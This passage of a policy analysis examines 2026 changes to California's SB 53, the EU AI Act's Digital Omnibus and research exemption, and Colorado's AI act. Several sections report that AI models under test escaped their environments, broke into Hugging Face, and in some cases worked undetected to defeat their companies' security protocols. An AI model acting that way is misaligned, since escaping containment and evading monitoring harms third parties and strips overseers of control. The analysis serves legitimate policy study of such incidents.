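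| Loss of control of a model causes death, injury, or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | The same, but only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The escapes look most like the third category, loss of control. But the enacted law counts loss of control only if it results in death or injury, and public accounts of the incidents describe break-ins. The second category requires harm from a risk that the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

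The fourth category is harder to rule out because it does not require an injury. The governor's later executive order describes agents that worked to defeat their companies' security protocols, in some cases undetected for months, and the drafters may have had such conduct in mind. Someone would still have to show that the models deceived their developer, that they did so outside any test designed to provoke the deception, and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. The state might have covered some of the incidents without an amendment by reading the law more broadly.

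OpenAI had not released the models, but that alone did not exempt them. SB 53 requires incident reports to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and it requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It is less clear whether the law covers models still in training, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations.

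Wiener has a good argument that his earlier texts would have done better. The July 2025 version covered any foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model) belonging to a large developer, regardless of the compute used to train that model, and it counted damage to property. A break-in that a company has to investigate and repair would probably have qualified. The argument is weaker for SB 1047, which required developers to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" within 72 hours, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and only when the incident demonstrably raised the risk of mass casualties or similarly grave harm.

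None of the three updating designs could have fixed the problem. SB 1047's agency could have changed the compute threshold, the Attorney General could have changed who counted as a large developer, and the Department reviews only its three definitions. All three designs were based on the assumption that the rules for which companies are regulated would go out of date first, and they left the definition of an incident to ordinary legislation.

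Drift does not explain the gap either, because legislators had taken property damage out of the definition only ten months before the Hugging Face break-in. Whether the law was inaccurate depends on whose intentions count. The September 2025 compromise deliberately left out loss of control without injury, so the text matched what its final drafters had agreed. But the law was also supposed to help the state learn about new risks early. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law's aim as producing evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. By that standard, the law missed some of the most important evidence of its first year.

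### From OpenAI's request to the November report

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but on 21 August 2026 it became the first major AI company to ask for a stronger version. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin points out that OpenAI defined those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in but not a model that evaded only OpenAI's own controls, and a warning would be most useful at that stage.

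Newsom acted four weeks later. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, dated 18 September, could not amend SB 53, because only the Legislature can do that. It gave the Government Operations Agency 59 days, until 16 November, to advise on at least four possible changes to state law:

- placing independent verification organisations inside the large developers' laboratories to carry out audits
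- having such organisations verify the safety plans and risk assessments that companies file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents, among them the recent ones

Only the last of these addresses the gap that the summer exposed. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down.

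The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on it as outside experts. The governor's office summarised it in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report's main recommendations are that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and expand incident reporting. Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

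The report also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The order's four questions did not cover this power or the state standards. The shutdown power goes further than SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have left the Attorney General to seek court orders.

The summary gives no new compute threshold. If the Legislature widens the definition of an incident but keeps the reporting duty tied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, developers still won't have to report an escape by a smaller, more efficient model. Applying the standards to "all" AI companies could solve this, but the state would then have to decide what to require of a startup compared with OpenAI.

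All of this is still a proposal. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. Opponents could then contest the plan in hearings, unless Congress displaces state AI laws first.

### What the scheduled review contributed

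The review had contributed very little by the time the state changed its approach. The California Department of Technology invited comments on the three definitions through an online form and said it would consider only those that arrived before 1 June 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face almost two months later. The Department's first report is due by 1 January 2027, and it is unclear whether the Department had finished it by early December. The executive order does not mention the review, and its own deadline fell more than six weeks before the report's.

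The incidents, by contrast, led to a request from a former opponent of the law within a month, an executive order within two, and a full set of recommendations within four. They also changed what politicians were willing to support. In September 2025, audits lacked the support to be included in SB 53, even with a start date of 2030. Fourteen months later, the governor recommended independent testing throughout a model's development.

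The review does have two advantages over this emergency process. It is more open, since anyone could submit comments and the Department reserved the right to publish them under the sender's name. It also covers a problem the incidents did not reveal. The Hugging Face break-in does not show whether 10^26 is the right number, so legislators who respond only to the incidents could repair one definition and let the other go out of date. If the Department reports on time, its advice on the threshold will reach the Legislature just as Becerra takes office. The review would have been even more useful if the statute had required the Department to examine every important definition and to reopen the review after a serious incident.

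### Updating in New York and Illinois

*Trust but Verify* credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than SB 53. It required incident reports within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The version the New York legislature passed in 2025 had no procedure for updating its definitions, and the California committee saw this as an advantage for SB 53.

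SB 53's updating clause gives California only a limited advantage over New York. New York's RAISE Act has no such clause, but legislators still amended it after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. California also needs a new law to change its definitions. SB 53 adds a yearly report that brings the need for updates to the attention of legislators who might otherwise ignore it.

Any state that copies California's enacted definition of an incident will also copy the gap in it. Yet if states update their laws separately, their definitions will diverge. Reason Foundation already saw this happening in 2025, when a Michigan bill covered companies based on their spending instead of compute. The foundation wanted states to follow the same national and international standards, which is roughly the Department's task under California's five criteria.

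### The case for keeping the law narrow

Supporters of a narrow law argue that nobody yet knows which safety measures work. They say a government can learn from the results if it makes companies disclose what they do, but may lock in bad technical measures if it prescribes them. Reason Foundation made this argument before the incidents and praised SB 53 for basing its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. It also feared that frequent reports would become a formality. Large developers must send risk summaries to the state every three months, or on another agreed schedule, even if nothing has changed, and important filings can be hard to spot among many routine ones.

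The business groups also worried about incident reports, because a developer often has no control over what other companies do with its model and may not know the facts of an incident within 15 days. A definition that requires death or injury is at least clear, and it keeps reports few enough for an emergency office to read.

The events of 2026 give this side some support. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed their incidents although the law did not require it, and the state began revising its law within weeks. But the public knows only about the incidents that companies noticed and chose to announce. A company with more to lose might have kept quiet, which SB 53 would have allowed.

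The argument for light duties also does not justify a narrow definition of what to report. Reporting an escape burdens a company far less than following a technical standard. Reason Foundation wanted rules to follow demonstrated risks, and near misses are demonstrated risks. Newsom's expert group had cited reporting systems in other fields that collect near misses as well as injuries. *Trust but Verify* likewise recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, co-led that expert group and now works at Anthropic, so it is not a detached assessment of SB 53. It still concludes that the law should not be the final step.

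SB 53's narrow scope is easier to defend when the alternative is the larger proposals of November. Restoring property damage to the definition and applying it to all of a large developer's models would probably have been enough to make OpenAI report the July break-in. Giving the state power to shut models down or cap AI-driven research would go much further. The incidents are evidence that companies can lose control of models under test, but they do not show that state officials would know when to intervene.

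## The EU AI Act, amended before most of it applied

Negotiators made the first large change to the EU's AI Act while it was still a draft, adding duties for general-purpose models to a proposal that regulated AI according to its uses. As late as November 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted the makers of these models to follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The deal reached the next month made the duties binding but applied the strictest ones only to models with "systemic risk".

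The duties for model providers were a late addition to the Act, but they applied on schedule from August 2025. The duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, had been in the proposal since 2021 and were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed them by 16 months.

### Ways to update the Act without a new law

Legislators gave the Commission several ways to keep the Act current. They also required regular reviews, which can lead to changes but do not change the Act by themselves.

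| Tool | What it can change | Who can object | Used by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act under Article 51 | The 10^25 threshold | Parliament or the Council can block it | Not by late July 2026, when the figure was still 10^25 |
| Delegated act on Annex XIII | The criteria for designating other models as a systemic risk | Parliament or the Council can block it | No sign of it; the Commission gave it low priority for 2026 |
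| Delegated act on Annex III | The list of high-risk uses, within eight fixed areas | Parliament or the Council can block it | No sign of it; the first review proposed no change |
| Guidelines | The Commission's published interpretation of the Act | Nobody has a veto | Yes, on prohibited practices and on general-purpose models |
| Code of practice | How model providers can show that they comply | Nobody has a veto, but companies can refuse to sign | Yes, in July 2025 |
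| Harmonised standards | The technical detail of the high-risk duties | Member states and Parliament can lodge formal objections | Too late for the original deadline |
| Article 112 reviews | Nothing directly | Nobody needs to | One report, in May 2026 |

Delegated acts change the binding text, so Parliament and the Council kept more control over them. Under Article 97, as worded in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), either institution can block a delegated act within three months, or six if it asks for more time. Either can also revoke the power to adopt these acts, which otherwise renews automatically every five years.

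The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy of the provision as of 27 July 2026, gives the Commission both the power and the duty to amend the compute threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". It mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons, though better algorithms suggest lowering the threshold and more efficient hardware suggests raising it. The Commission's published answers to questions about the Act describe the aim as continuing to single out the most advanced models, which suggests raising the threshold.

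Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal note that made a review of the threshold one of the Commission's priorities for the year. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

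The Omnibus made 43 numbered changes to the Act and took eight months to get through Parliament and the Council. During those months, the Commission left unchanged a figure that it could have changed largely by itself.

An outdated threshold does less damage in the EU than in California, because the European Commission can correct individual cases. It can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission notes in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

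The list of high-risk uses is harder to extend. The Commission can add a use only if the use falls within one of eight areas, such as employment, education or law enforcement, and is at least as risky as a use already on the list. Adding a ninth area requires a new law. Chatbots that offer emotional support, which one member state wanted to classify as high-risk, fit none of the eight areas well.

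Guidelines and codes of practice require the least procedure, and the Omnibus removed some of it. Before, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, which a committee of member states can block. Now it only publishes its own assessment of the code, after considering the opinion of the AI Board, where the member states sit. Member states have therefore lost their one formal chance to refuse a code. The legislators made the change because codes have limited formal legal effect, although providers do rely on the code to show compliance.

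### The first yearly review

The European Commission's *Article 112* sets out the timetable for reviews:

- every year, the list of high-risk uses and the list of prohibited practices
- by 2 August 2028, the eight high-risk areas, the transparency duties and the system of supervision
- by 2 August 2029, the whole Act
- by 2 August 2031, its enforcement

The 2028 and 2029 reviews repeat every four years. None of them is specifically about the compute threshold, so the first scheduled review that has to cover it is the general one in 2029. California instead requires a yearly review of who has to comply, and no review of anything else.

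The first yearly report, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), came out on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. It drew on older evidence, including 3,791 incidents from an international database, the latest from May 2025, and a public consultation that closed in July 2025. Most of the member states the Commission consulted thought it was too early to change either list, because they had no experience of enforcing them.

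The consultation drew 547 responses. Slightly more than 10% proposed new prohibitions and about 20% proposed changes to the high-risk list. The Commission described a significant number of the others as satisfied, but it counted respondents who skipped the question as satisfied, so the figures are weak evidence of support for the lists.

The report did identify one gap, which concerned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Act prohibited AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, but the Commission concluded that these bans did not apply because the systems do not manipulate their victims into doing anything. The Omnibus closed the gap two months later. The review probably had little to do with that, since Parliament voted on the final text less than four weeks after the report appeared.

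### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its amendments on 26 March. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April but disagreed over how to treat products already covered by EU safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament approved the compromise on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The Omnibus was published on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and entered into force on 27 July.

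| What applies | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
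| The two new prohibitions | None | 2 December 2026 |

The postponement exempts some systems for much longer than 16 months. A system already on the market when the high-risk duties start has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that selling one unit before the start date exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that launches a hiring tool in mid-2027 can therefore keep selling it after December 2027 without meeting the duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Under the old dates, the duties would have applied from the launch. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

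The new prohibitions cover realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks them by selling a system intended to make such material. It also breaks them if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks them only by setting out to produce the material.

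The Omnibus also expanded the role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Office is now the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, or on one from the same corporate group, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some areas, including critical infrastructure, policing and AI in regulated products. The AI Office can inspect offices, demand documents, make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Companies can see the preliminary findings against them and appeal to the Court of Justice.

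Other changes reduced what the Act requires. Machinery moved almost entirely out of the Act, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. A narrower definition of "safety component" covers fewer products. By August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts listing where product safety laws already give equal protection, so that those laws can apply instead of the AI Act's own duties. How much of the Act will apply to products is therefore still undecided.

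The amending law loosened one duty that was already in force. Since February 2025, companies had had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level. A guide to the changes on an independent website, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, describes the law as rolling back nothing already in force, which is right except for this change.

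### Why the standards mattered

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general. For example, a system has to be appropriately accurate, but the Act sets no figure for accuracy or way to measure it. The European standards bodies were supposed to turn these requirements into specifications that a company could test against. The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but they were not ready.

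If a company follows a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A company can comply without a standard, but it then has to work out for itself what the law demands, and a regulator might later disagree.

Without the standards, some manufacturers would also have lost a cheaper way to comply. Other EU laws let them check their own products instead of paying an outside assessor. Under the AI Act, they keep that option for high-risk AI only if they apply standards, or specifications from the Commission, that cover all the requirements. Otherwise they need an outside assessor, and many member states were late in setting up the system for approving assessors.

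### A start date tied to standards, or a fixed one

The Commission first proposed to start the high-risk duties when the standards were ready. The duties for Annex III uses would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that enough standards and other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. It argued that companies should not face the duties before they had the means to meet them.

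Parliament and the Council dropped the trigger and kept only the latest date. They cited legal certainty and the need to avoid further delays, and told the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time. A fixed date is easier to plan for, and it prevents the Commission and the standards bodies, where company experts do much of the drafting, from influencing when the law starts to apply.

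The duties can never start sooner under the fixed date than they would have under the Commission's version. If the Commission had confirmed the standards on 1 January 2027, for example, the duties would have started on 1 July, five months earlier than they will now. Any confirmation before June 2027 would have meant an earlier start. With a later confirmation, or none, the duties would have started on 2 December 2027, the same as the fixed date. Parliament and the Council therefore gave up the chance of earlier protection in exchange for certainty about the start date.

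How much certainty the new date provides depends on whether companies believe it. The original date was also fixed, but legislators changed it six days before the duties were due to apply. If the standards are late again, the duties will apply without them by default. Legislators were unwilling to let that happen in 2026, and companies may reasonably doubt that they will let it happen in 2027.

### Correction or concession?

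Supporters of the Omnibus can point out that the standards were late, and that enforcing the duties without them would have cost companies more without clearly protecting anyone better. An elected parliament and the national governments made the change through a proper procedure and published their reasons. They also left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged and added two prohibitions, which they probably would not have done if they had only wanted to please industry.

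In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, called for a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models. The Commission refused to pause the Act, but four months later it proposed delaying the high-risk duties. Digital rights groups said its wider package of changes to digital law rolled back fundamental rights.

The critics have a good point that the Commission helped cause the delay. The Act told the Commission to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by February 2026, and it was still preparing them in May. The Act also let the Commission write its own technical specifications if the standards were late, but those were not ready either. So part of the case for postponing the duties rested on work the Commission had not finished. Companies that had spent money preparing for August 2026 gained nothing over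 competitors that had waited, and more companies may wait next time. Colorado gave companies a similar reason to wait by repeatedly postponing its own AI law.

On balance, late standards justified some postponement, but they do not explain why the Omnibus also weakened the duty on staff training and moved machinery to other rules. They also did not make it necessary to exempt systems sold during the extra months unless someone later redesigns them. Legislators could have moved the start date and still given those systems a later deadline to comply, as they did for systems intended for public authorities.

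### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

The Omnibus left the Act's research exemption unchanged, and within weeks it was in dispute. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", The Next Web reported. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

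The Act exempts research, testing and development on models that a company has not yet placed on the market or put into service, but it does cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had not released its models, but it is unclear whether a test stays exempt after the model has left the test environment and attacked somebody else's computers.

There are at least three arguments for applying the Act:

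- The escape ended the exemption. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" once an agent starts operating in the real world. The difficulty is that the Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these break-ins.
- Internal use can count as placing a model on the market. The Commission told MLex that this was possible and that it would judge each incident separately. A recital of the Act offers some support, because it excuses purely internal use only where people's rights are unaffected. Applied widely, though, this reading would bring a good deal of ordinary laboratory work under the Act.
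- The company failed to assess its risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites people familiar with the Commission's plans who think the incidents could count as such a failure. Article 55 helps them, since it requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

The third argument stays closest to the text, but it is stronger for a model already on sale than for one never released. Legal experts had already questioned in October whether the Act covered these incidents, because both happened during testing.

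Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to say soon how it interprets the exemption. Judging each case separately "is not enough for legal certainty", he told MLex. He thought the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover escapes. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who sits on Ireland's AI advisory council, thinks it is already clear that the Act is not enough to regulate frontier models.

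Lagodinsky's request is reasonable. If the Commission settles the question through enforcement, it will act as both interpreter and prosecutor, and companies will learn what the rule is only after they may have broken it. Guidelines would at least tell them in advance, though nobody could veto them. Amending the Act would give the clearest and most legitimate answer, but even at the unusual speed of the Omnibus it would take most of a year.

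For now the AI Office is acting as if the Act covers testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report that the Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. In its first requests to leading developers, the Office asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. If the Commission fines either company, the fine can be up to 3% of yearly sales, and the company can ask the Court of Justice to decide what the exemption means.

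## Colorado's AI Act, replaced before it took effect

Colorado's AI Act covered many of the same uses of AI as the EU AI Act's high-risk duties, such as hiring and lending. Legislators postponed both, but the EU kept most of its high-risk duties, while Colorado replaced its law with one that leaves out the central duty. Governor Jared Polis signed the original law, Senate Bill 24-205 (SB 24-205), on 17 May 2024 and its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the original was due to take effect. The state has not enforced either law, and the replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

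### Two years of postponement

SB 24-205 covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person, such as whether to offer a job or a loan. It required the companies that build these systems (developers) and those that use them (deployers) to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects protected groups. A developer that followed the act's specific steps would have a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the official abstract in Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

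Polis signed the act "with reservations". In his letter to lawmakers, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024), he asked industry and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the duties were due to start on 1 February 2026, more than 20 months later. An earlier committee text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (2024), would have started them on 1 October 2025.

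Attempts to amend the law stalled in the 2025 session, according to *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter. Polis called a special session that August, and the proposals stalled again. Days before the session closed, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez proposed changing only the law's start date, to 30 June 2026. Polis then convened a working group of technology companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts, and its framework became the basis of SB 26-189.

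Legislators introduced the new bill on 1 May 2026, and both chambers had passed it by 9 May (FastDemocracy, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The legislature's analysts called their first estimate of the bill's effects preliminary "due to time constraints" (Armstrong and Vivek, *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note*, 2026). Anyone who had not taken part in the months of negotiations beforehand had about a week to respond to the bill.

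### The two laws side by side

| | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, a consequential decision | Any technology that computes an output from personal data, if the output "materially influences" such a decision |
| Areas of life | Eight, including legal services | Seven, without legal services |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None, but existing discrimination law applies |
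| Impact assessments | Yearly, and within 90 days of a modification | None |
| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes, though a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Explanation, correction of data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Liability | Only the attorney general enforces the act | The same, and courts split fault between developer and deployer in discrimination cases |
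| Rulemaking | The attorney general may make rules | The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by 1 January 2027 |

Suppose a landlord rejects a tenant because of a screening company's score. The first law would have required the landlord to assess the tool for discrimination before using it and every year afterward. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* instead requires the landlord to tell applicants about the tool, explain its role in the rejection, and offer to correct wrong data and have a person reconsider. The tenant can still sue under older discrimination law if the tool disadvantages a protected group. But the new act doesn't require anyone to check for this beforehand, and a single rejected tenant is unlikely to notice the pattern.

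Commentators disagree about whether this was a retreat. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. The new definition covers more technology, including ordinary scoring software not normally marketed as AI, but Arnold & Porter calls the change a dramatic narrowing. That seems right about the duties, which were meant to prevent discrimination and now mostly help people respond after a decision has gone against them.

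### What the early compliance work was worth

A company that had prepared for SB 24-205 could reuse much of that work. It can start with its existing list of decision-making systems, but now has to add conventional scoring tools. Its notices, explanations and procedures for human review carry over with some editing. Developers still have to document intended uses, known limitations and the kinds of training data.

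SB 26-189 dropped the costlier requirements, which were a risk management policy, an impact assessment and an annual review. This work still has some value, because complying with the new act is no defence to a discrimination claim, and a company that has tested its hiring software is better placed to answer one. Connecticut's new law also lets courts treat anti-bias testing as a mitigating factor. But a company that had waited until spring 2026 would have saved the cost of the assessments without breaking any rule.

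### Which cause did what

The revision began before the lawsuit and the federal intervention, which drew the most attention. Polis asked for changes in 2024, the legislature postponed the law in August 2025, and the working group was under way by October. President Trump issued his executive order against state AI laws in December, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026.

xAI brought six constitutional claims. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, it argued that the law would make developers promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected that the law exempted discrimination intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, the first time the federal government had directly joined a suit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S.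 joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). It argued that a company watching for unequal results would have to adjust its system by race or sex to remove them, which would itself violate equal protection.

That claim challenged a specific provision, the diversity exemption. The argument about monitoring is much broader, since it would also threaten older laws that hold employers responsible for unequal effects. No court has ruled on either argument. The state did not oppose the intervention and had little reason to, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join such cases.

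On 27 April a magistrate judge approved a pause in enforcement that the parties had agreed to, without ruling on the merits of xAI's claims. Law360's *X. AI LLC v. Weiser* (2026) reports that Attorney General Philip Weiser agreed to wait while lawmakers considered replacing the law. The pause, in turn, probably affected the bargaining over the replacement. Until then, consumer groups could have refused a weak bill and let SB 24-205 take effect on 30 June. They lost most of that leverage four days before the new bill appeared, because the attorney general was the old law's only enforcer and would not have been enforcing it when it took effect.

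The governor's doubts kept the law open to change, and the 2025 stalemate led to the negotiations that produced a new framework. The federal campaign and the lawsuit made the old law a worse fallback for its supporters. It is harder to tell how much they also shaped the new law's content. The replacement has neither the duty nor the exemption that xAI and the Justice Department attacked, but businesses had wanted a lighter law from the beginning.

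### The pause also covers the new law

The judge's order bars Weiser from enforcing SB 24-205 "or any legislation replacing or amending" it that passed in the same session, which includes SB 26-189. xAI must request an injunction within 28 days of the final rules, and Weiser may not act on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court decides that request. If he adopts the rules on 1 January 2027, xAI will have until 29 January to file. The new duties will have started by then, but Weiser will be unable to enforce them for weeks or months. Under the order's wording, he also could not punish violations from that period later.

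It is unclear whether the order protects only xAI or also every other employer and lender in the state. The order names no company, so it seems to cover everyone, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI.

The effective-date clause of SB 26-189 postpones most of the act, apparently including the repeal of SB 24-205, to 1 January 2027. On a literal reading, SB 24-205 therefore took effect on 30 June and stays in force until the new year. Lawyers have generally treated it as never having taken effect, and the pause means the question has little practical importance.

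### The federal campaign against state AI laws

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has to come from Congress or from a valid federal rule, and courts decide whether state and federal law conflict. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, therefore directed federal agencies to act against state AI laws in several ways. Colorado's was the only state AI law the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

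- **Lawsuits.** A new AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department challenges state laws in court. After Colorado, the department backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports.
- **A list of targets.** The Commerce Department was supposed to identify "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. It had still not published the list in May, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).
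- **Consumer protection law.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state law. It published a proposal on 1 July and took comments until the end of that month.
- **Congress.** The order called for a bill to preempt conflicting state laws, and the administration published a legislative framework in March 2026. Congress has not enacted one.

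The FTC argues that a law like Colorado's pushes developers to alter accurate outputs, which deceives users. Arnold & Porter notes that the proposal applies this argument to SB 26-189 as well, because of that law's liability provisions. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC had not shown how obeying state law deceives anyone and has no authority to preempt it (EPIC (2026)). Another weakness is that the proposal targets companies that distort outputs for *undisclosed* purposes, so a company that corrected a biased hiring tool and told its customers could apparently obey both federal and state law. And the liability that remains in Colorado comes from general discrimination law, which applied to employers long before they used AI.

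The campaign had won little in court by December 2026. In Minnesota, a federal judge refused an injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed. In Colorado, xAI had waited almost two years, but the state agreed to the pause, so no judge had to consider the delay. The Colorado docket showed no request for an injunction by mid-November.

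### A review period, or a second chance to bargain?

A law is easiest to correct before anyone has built a compliance system around it. Colorado used its delay to bring businesses and consumer advocates into the same negotiation, and legislators then voted on the result. The House had passed SB 24-205 by 41 votes to 22, as The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports. It passed the replacement by 57 to 6, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. The delay can be seen as an informal review, which Polis had publicly requested, that turned a divisive law into one most legislators could accept. The vote is weaker evidence of this than it looks, though, because opponents of regulation will often prefer a light law to a strict one that is about to start.

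One argument against the delay is that it gave legislators no evidence about how the law worked. Nobody had complied with SB 24-205, so legislators had no assessments to read and no enforcement record, only predictions from companies about its cost and from advocates about whom it would help. A law that has not taken effect also lacks the support that makes other statutes hard to undo. No business had reorganised around it, and the people it would have protected from a biased score could not know who they were. The companies that would have paid for the assessments knew the law would affect them, and every postponement gave them another chance to object. Under the committee's draft, the duties would have started in October 2025, before Trump signed his order.

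Bargaining has continued since the replacement passed. Weiser's October draft of the rules presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that this would apply even when a reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as the software. The deployer could rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, which it could supply more easily than a rejected applicant could. The Chamber also wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the duties. Weiser has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Consumer groups asked for stronger rules at a hearing. As of 20 November, the duties were still due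 to start on 1 January, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*.

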